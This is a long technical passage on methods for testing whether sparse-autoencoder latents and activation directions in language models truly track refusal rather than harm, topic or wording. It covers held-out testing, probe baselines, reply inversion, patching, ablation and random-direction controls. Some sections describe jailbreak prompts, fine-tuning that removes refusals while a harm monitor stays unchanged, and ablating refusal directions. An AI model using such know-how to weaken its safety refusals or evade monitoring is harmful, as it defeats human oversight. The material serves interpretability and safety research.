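The paper also took the 1,000 highest-ranked latents for each of 11 sets of requests and found that between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. It interprets these as a shared core of refusal features. But lists this long may include latents that never fire at the decision position, which score exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents scored above zero for a set, these silent latents would have filled the remaining places, and they could be the same ones every time. Most of the sets also drew their harmless requests from one shared pool, so a latent that happened to fire little on those requests would rank higher on many lists at once. The overlap may still be real, and the lowest score on each list would help show whether it is.

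A useful check is to shuffle the "declined" and "accepted" labels at random and repeat the whole search. Any separation that then appears is due to chance, and the best score from many shuffles shows how high a score chance can produce. Unlike the calculation above, this check works even when latents tend to fire together or differ widely in how often they fire.

### Testing on new requests

The more direct remedy is to find the feature on one set of requests and measure it on another. If the researcher used ten new requests of each kind to retest the 84 latents that had passed by chance, each would again have about a 0.005 chance of passing, so most likely none would. A latent that truly fires on 90% of declined requests and 10% of accepted ones would almost always pass again.

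Researchers must not use the new requests to make any choice, whether of the feature, the layer, the token, the threshold or the number of latents to combine. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* used only training and validation prompts for all its choices. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests groups of latents as classifiers of sentiment and topic using cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts and hold out each in turn. It chooses the latents again each time a different part is held out. A common mistake is to choose the latents once on all the data and cross-validate only the classifier, because the held-out part has then already influenced the choice of latents.

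Near copies can also undo the separation. If a request about picking a lock is on one side and a request about picking a door lock is on the other, a feature that responds to locks will pass on both. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* grouped exact and near duplicates before dividing its 1,800 prompts, and kept all reworded versions of a prompt on the same side. In XSTest, it would make sense to keep each harmless question together with the similarly worded harmful one.

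When Yeo and colleagues compared ways of finding refusal features, they chose the features on the same requests they used for the evaluation. They say they wanted to learn which method finds the smallest set of features that affects refusal, not how well the features generalise. Since every method had the same advantage, the ranking of methods may well be right, but the absolute results are probably too favourable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* began with a single harmful request and a written refusal. It collected latents that fired on at least five tokens of the refusal and kept the one that worked best for steering. The steering tests used other requests, so they are a fair test of whether the latent can induce refusals, but they don't show whether it fires on declined requests and stays silent on accepted ones. The search covered only the words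 of the refusal, so the latent might not be active before the reply begins.

A direction computed from averages is less likely to fit the requests by chance, because the researcher computes one vector instead of searching through thousands. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeatedly drew 32 refused harmful and 32 accepted harmless requests from a large pool. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool, but the similarity with a direction from XSTest was only 0.70. Testing only on held-out requests from the same dataset would have missed this drop, so at least some test requests should come from a different source.

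### What the strongest passages leave out

The passages that activate a latent most strongly usually determine its label, but they can't replace the counts above. They don't measure sensitivity, because they all come from requests on which the latent fired. All of them could be refusals even if the latent was silent on nine refusals out of ten. They also leave out weak firings. Smith and colleagues note, as a known problem with SAEs, that small activations often don't seem interpretable, yet with a threshold of zero a weak firing counts as much as a strong one. A latent that fires most strongly on refusals may also fire weakly on thousands of ordinary requests.

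The top passages also depend on the dataset. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 labelled each latent from the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly. One latent got a label about writing harmful public messages when the prompts came from all four datasets, and "Unsupported modality request" when they came from CoCoNot, which includes requests for things a text model cannot do. The paper concludes that such latents respond to context. But GPT-4 would have found a theme in the top 20 prompts from any dataset, so a latent for something broader, perhaps a request that the model can't simply carry out, would produce the same pair of labels.

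In 2024, Templeton and colleagues rated the specificity of some of their features, by which they meant whether the concept is present when the feature fires. In the terms used here, that is closer to precision. High ratings are good evidence that a feature doesn't fire on unrelated text, but they don't show how often it fails to fire when the concept is present.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often latents fail to fire on text similar to the text that activates them. For each latent, they collected 15 passages on which it fired, had a language model write ten new passages like them, and counted how many of the new ones made the latent fire. They wrote no description of the latent, so a bad description could not cause a low score. Of 1,347 latents from one large dictionary, all with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired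 on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

Poor imitation explains little of why some new passages failed to make a latent fire. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of those passages indistinguishable from the latent's original examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Most latents still did well, and low sensitivity affected about 6% of the interpretable ones. The study left out rare latents and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages, so the overall results may look better than they should. A high score would not prove that a latent detects refusals, because Tian and colleagues compare each latent with its own examples. A latent that fires on every refusal about weapons and on no other refusal would get a perfect score.

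### Splitting and absorption

SAE latents often cover only part of a concept. One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. For example, a smaller dictionary might have one latent for refusals in general, while a larger one might have separate latents for refusing weapons requests, medical questions and insults. Each of these would have low sensitivity to refusals as a whole, even if together they covered nearly all of them.

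When a feature is split across several latents, researchers can count the group as firing when any member fires, but this raises the false alarm rate. If ten latents each fire independently on 1% of accepted requests, the group fires on nearly 10% of them.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics latent that fails to fire on algebra because an algebra latent fires in its place. Training favors this because it penalizes one active latent less than two, and the algebra latent can take over what the mathematics latent would have contributed. Similarly, a latent that looks general and fires on many kinds of refusal could fail to fire on weapons requests because a latent for refusing those has absorbed it. This gap would not be visible in the passages that activate the general latent most. A researcher who saw that it did not fire on a weapons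 request might conclude that the model had not represented refusal there, when another latent was representing it.

Measuring sensitivity separately for each category of request shows where a latent misses refusals. A latent that fires on 80% of refusals overall may fire on about 80% in every category, or on all refusals in most categories and none in the rest. The second pattern suggests absorption.

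Larger dictionaries seem to make the problem worse. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the larger dictionary was less stable than the smaller one at recovering the model's performance from attention outputs. The paper suggests splitting and absorption as a possible cause but did not test this.

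### Does the feature beat a plain linear probe?

A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property from a model's activations. It takes the whole activation vector $z$, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

$$p(\text{declined}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Probes take little compute to train, and they make a good baseline for a refusal feature. If a probe predicts refusals much better than the feature does, the activations contain information about refusal that the feature leaves out.

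The Google DeepMind study made this comparison for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which disguised harm differently. They also added prompts that contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as how many words the text had. Probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

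The SAE's reconstruction seems to cause part of the problem. Smith and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse on new kinds of prompts than probes trained on the original activations. So some of the information that identifies harmful intent was in the reconstruction error.

The latents did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, a plain probe might have learned to detect brackets.

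Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAE latents. Sam Marks, who has used SAE features in his own research, objected that even an SAE that broke activations into human concepts perfectly might not yield probes that generalise better. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks has a point about generalisation, but his objection does not apply to the result for single latents. If no single latent can separate the training prompts, none in those dictionaries should be called "the harmful intent feature", regardless of how well the probes generalise.

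Other comparisons point the same way, though less strongly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that SAE probes sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Its co-first authors, Subhash and Josh, report in a post on the project that SAE probes improved when they used the maximum or mean over tokens. A plain probe that learned which tokens to attend to removed most of that advantage. A probe should therefore get the same choice of tokens as the feature it is compared with. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools commercially, argues that such comparisons may undervalue SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data much like the training data. This criticism is fair for many of the comparisons, but it applies less to the Google DeepMind study, which changed both the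 datasets and the disguises.

Probes are also an imperfect standard. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.9 for probes that detect harmful intent, and about 0.9 from early layers alone. An AUC of 0.9 for a refusal feature on harmful and harmless requests is therefore unremarkable, and the signal may come from the wording of the request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested for this by comparing its probes with predictions based on the words of the prompts. The probes clearly did better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set. Including a classifier that uses only the text of the request would be sensible in any test of a refusal feature.

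Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether requests are harmful rather than whether the model declines them. Smith and colleagues labeled requests "harmful" even when the model answered them. In the discussion that Marks started, another commenter suggested that predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse, would be a more informative test of SAEs.

Yeo and colleagues ran a similar test, in which SAE features did better than the full activations. They trained one probe on the full activations and another on a handful of refusal features, both using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They tested both probes on plain harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered.

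| Model | Probe | Accuracy on plain requests | Accuracy on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Full activations | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma | Refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama | Full activations | 97% | 3% |
| Llama | Refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The two studies scored the probes differently, which makes this result look like the opposite of Google DeepMind's. Yeo and colleagues counted a probe as right if it grouped the disguised requests with the harmless ones, as the model's own behaviour did. The disguised requests were in fact harmful, and the full-activation probe for Llama classed 97% of them that way, which Smith and colleagues would have scored as a success. That probe was trained on labels for harm, and it still detected harm. A fairer comparison for the refusal features would be a probe trained on requests from all four groups, labelled by whether the model declined.

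## Telling refusal apart from harmfulness, topic and wording

A refusal feature and a harm feature should both fire on refused harmful requests and not on accepted harmless ones, so only the mismatched groups, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, can distinguish them. Suppose a test contains 90 refused harmful requests, 10 accepted harmful, 10 refused harmless and 90 accepted harmless. A feature that tracks only harm fires on 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the accepted ones, as a good refusal feature might. But it mispredicts refusal in all 20 mismatched cases, because it fires on the 10 harmful requests that the model accepted and not on the 10 harmless ones that it refused.

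Harm is not the only thing that can pass for refusal on these requests.

| What the feature tracks | Refused harmful (90) | Accepted harmful (10) | Refused harmless (10) | Accepted harmless (90) | Share of declined requests | Share of accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent | 100% | 0% |
| Harm | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent | 90% | 10% |
| Refusal because of harm | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent | 90% | 0% |
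| Alarming words | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent | 100% | 10% |

The last row assumes that all the requests contain alarming words except the accepted harmless ones.

All four features get a perfect separation score on the two matched groups. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare refused with accepted requests twice, once among the harmful requests and once among the harmless ones. Only the refusal feature fires more on the refused requests both times. The feature for alarming words passes the harmless comparison, but it would fail if the accepted harmless requests contained the same words. With only ten requests per mismatched group, a feature that fires on none of the ten accepted harmful requests could still, at 95% confidence, fire on up to 26% of such requests.

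### Reading the same request at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues used all four groups to test whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and at the decision position. They suspected that refusal forms at the template tokens between these two positions, because the models refused less often when those tokens were missing.

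They first averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, which gave two centres at each layer and position. They then scored each mismatched request by the centre it was closer to:

$$s^{l}(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu^{l}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu^{l}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here $h$ is the request's activation at layer $l$ and each $\mu$ is a centre. A request with a cosine of 0.8 to the refused harmful centre and 0.7 to the other scores 0.1, so it is closer to the refused harmful centre. If the activations reflect harm, accepted harmful requests should score above zero and refused harmless ones below it. If they reflect refusal, the signs should be reversed.

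| Position | Accepted harmful requests are closer to | Refused harmless requests are closer to | What the grouping follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless | Harm |
| Decision position | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful | Refusal |

The scores in this comparison are averages over many requests. The refusal pattern appeared from early layers onwards in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request showed the harm pattern for both mismatched groups in all three models.

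The reversal between the two tokens matters because the groups came from different datasets. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of plainly harmful requests. Many of the accepted harmful ones came from SORRY-Bench, and all the refused harmless ones came from XSTest. A difference in style between datasets could produce the pattern at one token, but it's unlikely to produce both patterns, since the same requests group differently at each token.

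The harm pattern is the more doubtful of the two. Some of the accepted harmless requests also came from XSTest, so the refused ones may be close to them because their style is similar. Punctuation may also account for some of the difference, because the last token of the request varies. The AdvBench requests that the paper quotes are commands, while its XSTest examples end in a question mark. At the decision position, the token is the same for every prompt.

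The scores for individual requests were less uniform than the averages. In Llama 2, many of the accepted harmful requests had a positive harm reading, which suggests that the model represented the harm and answered anyway, but it may not have represented the harm in the rest. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split among prompts written to get around refusals. Some lowered the refusal reading and left the harm reading high, while persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm reading too.

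### A question that separates harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues next subtracted one centre from the other at each position, which gave a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the decision position. When they added either one to harmless requests, Llama 3 began to refuse, at rates of up to 94% for the harm direction and 100% for the refusal direction. A count of refusals therefore couldn't show whether the two directions did different things. The researchers needed a task in which more harm and more refusal would lead to opposite replies, and they called it reply inversion:

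1. Take a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and put it after the words "User wants to".
2. Add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Check the answer without any intervention. It should be "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
4. Add one of the directions while the model processes the prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

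In an ordinary conversation, "Certainly" opens a helpful reply and "No" opens a refusal. In this task, a model should switch from "No" to "Certainly" if it represents the request as more harmful, but stay with "No" if it is only more inclined to refuse.

In Qwen2, pushing along the harm direction changed "No" to "Certainly" on harmless requests, while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". On harmful requests, pushing against the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but pushing against the refusal direction did not. The results were similar in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question.

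When the researchers pushed against the refusal direction on harmless requests, the model tended to answer "Certainly", so an unchanged "No" does not necessarily mean that the direction had no effect. Less refusal should not make a harmless request seem more harmful, so the direction probably affects whether the model chooses words of acceptance or words of refusal.

The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole prompt, including the template tokens just before the answer. At those tokens it could push the model directly towards "No" and hide any change in how the model judged the request. The test is therefore better evidence that the harm direction changes the judgement of harm than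 that the refusal direction does not change it.

The harm direction also depends on which harmful requests are used to compute it. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues pushed against several harm directions on requests about hate, harassment and violence. The direction from the same category changed the answer to "No" every time. The direction from requests about political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and a direction averaged over all categories did so 52% of the time. Refusal directions from different categories were much more alike than the harm directions were. A feature labelled "harm" may therefore respond to only some kinds of harm, and a test on one category won't reveal this.

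### When behaviour changes and the harm reading does not

A direct way to separate harm from refusal is to keep the requests the same and change whether the model refuses them. Zhao and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on between 50 and 400 harmful requests, each paired with a reply that complied. The model then began to accept harmful requests outside the training set, but its harm reading on those requests stayed almost the same, regardless of the number of training examples.

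This is good evidence that the harm reading does not track refusal, because the replies changed even though the requests didn't. Someone monitoring the reading would see that the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it had stopped declining the harmful ones.

A further result makes the division between the two tokens less neat. After fine-tuning, the researchers took the average activation at the decision position for harmful requests that the model now accepted, and subtracted the average for accepted harmless requests. The difference still worked as a refusal direction. When it was added to harmless requests, the model refused most of them, though slightly fewer after more fine-tuning. Because the model had accepted both sets, activations at the decision position must reflect something besides the choice to refuse or accept. It could be information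 about harm, or a remnant of the refusal signal that no longer determines the reply. Zhao and colleagues call their paper an existence proof that harm is separable from refusal, and allow that the two may be interleaved.

### What affects the refusal decision

Later work also finds separate directions for harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports them in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

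A low cosine between a harm direction and a refusal direction is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on which tokens the researcher uses to compute them. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared such directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the prompt and 0.98 with one from the same token, although the directions in the second pair came from overlapping sets of requests. What a request says can mostly be read at the request's own tokens, while the decision whether to refuse forms at the template tokens, so directions from these two places tend to be nearly at right angles anyway.

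Reblitz-Richardson instead used patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one request might ask for help planning how to embezzle an employer's funds, and the other for help planning how to handle them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request's run into the other's and measured how much this changed the strength of the refusal direction at the decision position. Copying only part of the difference between the two runs shows which part affects refusal.

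In the first 23 pairs, copying the whole difference changed the refusal reading by 0.083. Copying only the part along the harm direction changed it by 0.026, and copying a random part changed it by less than 0.001. Reblitz-Richardson then copied more and more moral content, using directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text, and also measured the effect on a moral-judgement direction, which separates approval from disapproval. The refusal reading was measured on 42 pairs, including those from a replication.

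| Moral directions copied | Share of the full effect on refusal | Share of the full effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

The harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Adding more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm, not on the wider moral content that influences its judgements.

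The first half of that conclusion is too strong. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, about two-thirds comes from other differences between the paired requests, which might include topic, wording or kinds of harm that a single direction misses. The gap between refusal and judgement is also uncertain. The main estimate is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 39, and Reblitz-Richardson's power calculation suggests that settling it would take about 140 pairs. The experiment also measured the outcome inside the model rather than as a change in its replies.

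Other models gave different results, so a researcher who has separated harm from refusal in one model still has to check others. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for harm alone, and 79% of the effect on judgement. Refusal in that model seems to draw on much more than harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying moral content reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal, compared with 38% for harm alone. This makes OLMo's pattern unlikely there, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether Qwen resembled Llama. There was no patching result for GPT-OSS-20B. During that model's reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with other moral content, but this is only a correlation.

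Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply-inversion test. Pushing along the harm direction changed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result failed a control that used random directions of the same size. In that comparison, the harm direction changed no answers and pushed them towards "safe". The paper therefore bases its causal claim on the Qwen result alone. This doesn't refute the finding of Zhao and colleagues, because they tested an earlier Llama model. However, they compared the harm direction with the refusal direction and not with random ones, so their finding needs the same control.

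### Wording, length and source

A feature can also pass a test because the declined requests differ from the accepted ones in ways unrelated to harm or refusal, most often because they come from different sources. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computed a refusal direction from 450 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 450 harmless ones in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. This standard procedure builds any difference between the two datasets into the direction.

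Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how serious this problem can be for probes that detect harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. On two harmful datasets not used in training, they recognised at most 43% of the requests, and in several cases under 1%. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets.

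To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of these sentences as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the sentences to break up the original pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The meaning was harmless in both versions, so the probes had mostly been responding to the pattern. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions as harmful.

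These results reflect the probes and their training data, and don't show that the models fail to represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96% of the time on every dataset. The probes could fit their training data just as well by detecting phrasing as by detecting harm. Some of the altered sentences are also in odd English, which may have added to the probes' errors.

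The harm reading that Zhao and colleagues used did much better on alarming words, correctly classing 79% to 100% of the XSTest questions that the models had wrongly refused. Their harmless examples included other XSTest questions, which probably helped, because alarming words then appeared in both the harmful and the harmless examples. But their reading also depended on the source of the examples. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few dozen examples from that dataset, it detected 83% to 95%.

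Prompt length needs a separate check. If declined requests average 12 words and accepted ones 40, a latent that responds to short prompts will separate the two groups very well. Reading the latent at the decision position doesn't prevent this, because attention can carry information about prompt length to that token. Researchers can match the groups for length, or report how well length alone predicts refusal.

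Template tokens should cause no difference between the groups, but only if the researcher formats every request the same way. If only the harmful requests come with a system prompt, the activations at the decision position will also reflect the system prompt. The same problem arises if one set contains single questions and the other contains longer conversations.

Topic is harder to balance, because people seldom ask about some topics for harmless reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* held topic fixed by rewriting the 32 prompts used to compute a direction, so that each kept its subject but called for a different kind of refusal. The researchers then recomputed the direction and added it to Gemma's activations on a set of harmful requests. They measured how many refusals gave the reason that matched the rewritten prompts, and concluded that such directions mainly track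 the reason for a refusal rather than the topic of the request.

That is reassuring about topic, but it means that a refusal direction may contain a particular reason for refusing as well as the refusal itself. Khindkar and Povarova, for example, computed a direction from harmful and ordinary requests and added it while Gemma 2 responded to questions about itself. The model already refused these questions and continued to do so, but its vocabulary changed. Words about content safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for a random direction. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had counted only refusals.

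### Matched requests

The usual way to control for topic and wording is to use pairs of requests that differ as little as possible, such as XSTest's harmless questions and their harmful counterparts, or Reblitz-Richardson's pairs. But such pairs do not separate harmfulness from refusal if the model declines the harmful request and answers the harmless one.

To separate refusal from harmfulness, a researcher needs pairs of examples that differ in only one of them. One option is to keep the request fixed and change whether the model declines it, for example with a different system prompt. This keeps the wording of the request the same, but the system prompt also affects the activations. The other option is to compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones.

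Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, took the second option with 213 sets of four prompts. Each set shares a topic and a template, such as "How can I find the phone number for…?" One prompt names something that doesn't exist, so the model should decline because it can't know the answer. A second names a real and sensitive target, so the model should decline for safety reasons. The other two are controls, slightly edited to be answerable. The researchers kept a set only if all six models they studied refused the first two prompts and answered the controls.

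They subtracted each control from the corresponding refused prompt, which gave one direction for refusals from lack of knowledge and one for refusals on safety grounds. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A question about something that doesn't exist is not dangerous, so what the directions share can't be harm alone. This shared component is a better candidate for refusal itself than a direction computed only from harmful and harmless requests.

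Son and colleagues also tried to rule out the shared templates as an explanation, but their check does not work. They argued that if templates alone made the two refused prompts similar, the two controls should be at least as similar to each other. They found this, with a cosine of 0.94 for the controls and 0.90 for the refused prompts in Llama. The subtraction deals with the templates better because it removes whatever a prompt and its control have in common, but it doesn't remove what the two edits have in common. If both edits usually replaced an obscure name with a familiar one, the two directions would agree partly for that reason.

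### If a model declined all and only harmful requests

Suppose a model declined every harmful request and accepted every harmless one. Both mismatched groups would be empty, and a harm feature would fire on exactly the same requests as a refusal feature. Comparing when the two features fire could not tell them apart, however many requests we tested. Similarly, in a standard example from philosophy, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, but "has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things.

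The strength of a feature might help show whether it tracks harmfulness or refusal. If the model was certain to decline both a request about shoplifting and one about mass murder, and the feature was much stronger on the second, that would suggest it tracks harmfulness. But the refusals might also differ in firmness, and the feature could be tracking that. Timing is no more decisive, because a feature that appeared before the template tokens could still be an early refusal signal.

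A researcher could also put harmful text inside a harmless request, for example by asking the model to count the words in a set of instructions for making a weapon. The model would answer this request, so a feature that activated on it would be tracking harmful content, not refusal. If the feature stayed inactive, it might track either refusal or the harmfulness of the request as a whole, since both are absent here.

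Interventions could do more to separate refusal from harmfulness, because they create combinations that never occur in the model's normal behaviour. The reply-inversion test needs no mismatched requests. If adding a direction makes the model judge harmless requests to be harmful, even when it must express that judgement with a word of acceptance, "harm" is a better label for the direction than "refusal". This assumes that the model responds to artificially altered activations much as it would to natural ones, which is hard to check when no natural cases exist. The model might also use a single internal quantity both to judge harm and to decide whether to refuse. Changing that quantity would then affect both, and neither label would be more correct.

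Real models are not perfect in this way, but developers are trying to make them so. As a model makes fewer mistakes, there are fewer mismatched requests to test a feature on, so the case for calling the feature "refusal" must depend more on interventions.

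## Testing whether a feature causes refusal

A feature can fire on exactly the requests a model refuses and still have no effect on its replies. To find out whether the feature causes refusal, researchers change its activation while the model runs and check whether the replies change.

Researchers can test whether a feature causes refusal by raising or lowering it. The feature is sufficient for refusal if raising it makes the model decline requests it would otherwise accept. It is necessary if lowering it stops the model from declining requests it otherwise would. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats these tests as complementary and holds that both are needed to support a claim that one direction controls a behaviour.

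| Raising it adds refusals | Lowering it removes refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature helps cause these refusals |
| Yes | No | The feature can trigger refusal, but the model has another route to it |
| No | Yes | Refusal needs this feature together with something else |
| No | No | The feature only accompanies refusal, or the change was too small |

Researchers often call a feature sufficient for refusal if raising it produces refusals more often than a control does, whereas in logic a sufficient condition always produces its effect. The refusal rate therefore matters as much as the label. The result also holds only for the kind of refusal tested. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but even five directions together did not reliably control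 refusals in general contexts. Several different directions worked about equally well for the safety refusals, so a feature that passes the test may not be the only one that would.

### Ways of changing a feature

The simplest way to raise a feature is to add its direction to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Here $x$ is the activation at some layer and token, $r$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) adds the whole difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In the earlier two-number example, adding the refusal direction (2, 0) to the harmless average (1, 1) gives the harmful average (3, 1). The addition therefore moves the activation for a typical harmless request to where it would be for a typical harmful one. For an SAE latent, researchers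 add its decoder direction instead.

Adding takes no account of how strong the feature already was. Clamping does, because it sets the feature to a chosen strength:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and use the SAE's encoder to get the strength of every latent.
2. Replace the strength of the latent under test with a fixed value, such as its average on declined requests.
3. Use the decoder to turn the strengths back into an activation vector, and add back the reconstruction error.
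4. Put this vector in place of the original and let the model continue.

If the researcher leaves out the reconstruction error, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction can change the reply even when no latent has changed. In that case, the baseline should pass through the SAE too. Yeo and colleagues also found that they had to set latent strengths directly when testing harmless requests, because refusal latents are close to zero on those requests and multiplying them by three barely changes them.

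Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the model, so the value is one that the model produced by itself:

1. Run the model on a request it declines, such as one for the steps to build a bomb, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a similar request that it accepts, such as one for the steps to build a cake.
3. At one point in the second run, replace the activation, or only the feature's strength, with the saved value.
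4. Let the model continue, and measure how much more likely the opening of a refusal has become.

This tests sufficiency, and copying in the other direction tests necessity. The two requests normally need the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart. Patching thousands of latents one at a time is slow, so Yeo and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each latent. Because these are only estimates, and only for single words, the researchers also changed the selected features and read whole replies.

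Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activations while the model runs and leaves the rest unchanged. For an SAE latent, this means setting its strength to zero, its normal value on most text. A direction's usual value on harmless requests may be well above zero, though, so ablating it could produce a value that never occurs in ordinary use.

### Controls

Any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes, so the main control is to repeat the intervention at the same size with a random direction or random features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers added the direction of one refusal latent to the activations of Qwen3-4B, then did the same with a random latent, and counted refusals on XSTest.

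| Intervention | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 68.5% |
| Random latent | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Refusal latent | 51.6% | 95.0% |

Steering with a randomly chosen latent cut refusals of harmful requests from 68.5% to 2.3%. In a necessity test without controls, a drop that large would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the tested latent was necessary for refusal. The paper concludes that random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. It counted refusals by matching phrases, so it would have counted broken text as non-refusal. However, the refusal latent added many refusals of harmless requests, while the random latent added none. An increase in refusals is usually harder to produce by chance than a decrease, because a damaged model is unlikely to write a coherent refusal by accident.

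Steering a model along a random direction can increase refusals as much as steering it along a refusal direction. *EmoRSS* raised a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 6.25% to 8.85%. A random direction of the same size produced the same increase. The paper says its refusal interventions had larger effects than the random ones, but for this direction that is true only of the first-token probabilities, not the complete replies. Raising a group of refusal latents brought the refusal rate to 11.72%, compared with 9.38% for a random group. The gap was much wider in Llama-3.1-8B, where the refusal group increased the rate from 17.19% to 32.81% and the random group increased it to 17.71%.

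One or two random directions are not enough as controls. A feature no different from a random direction would still have a larger effect than three random controls about one time in four, so that result is weak evidence. It would beat 19 controls only one time in 20. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that decline questions an image cannot answer, claims specificity only relative to the control directions it used. It also included a direction computed from the same data with shuffled labels. This is a tougher control because it reflects the ways in which these requests really differ, while a purely random direction may point where the model's activations hardly vary.

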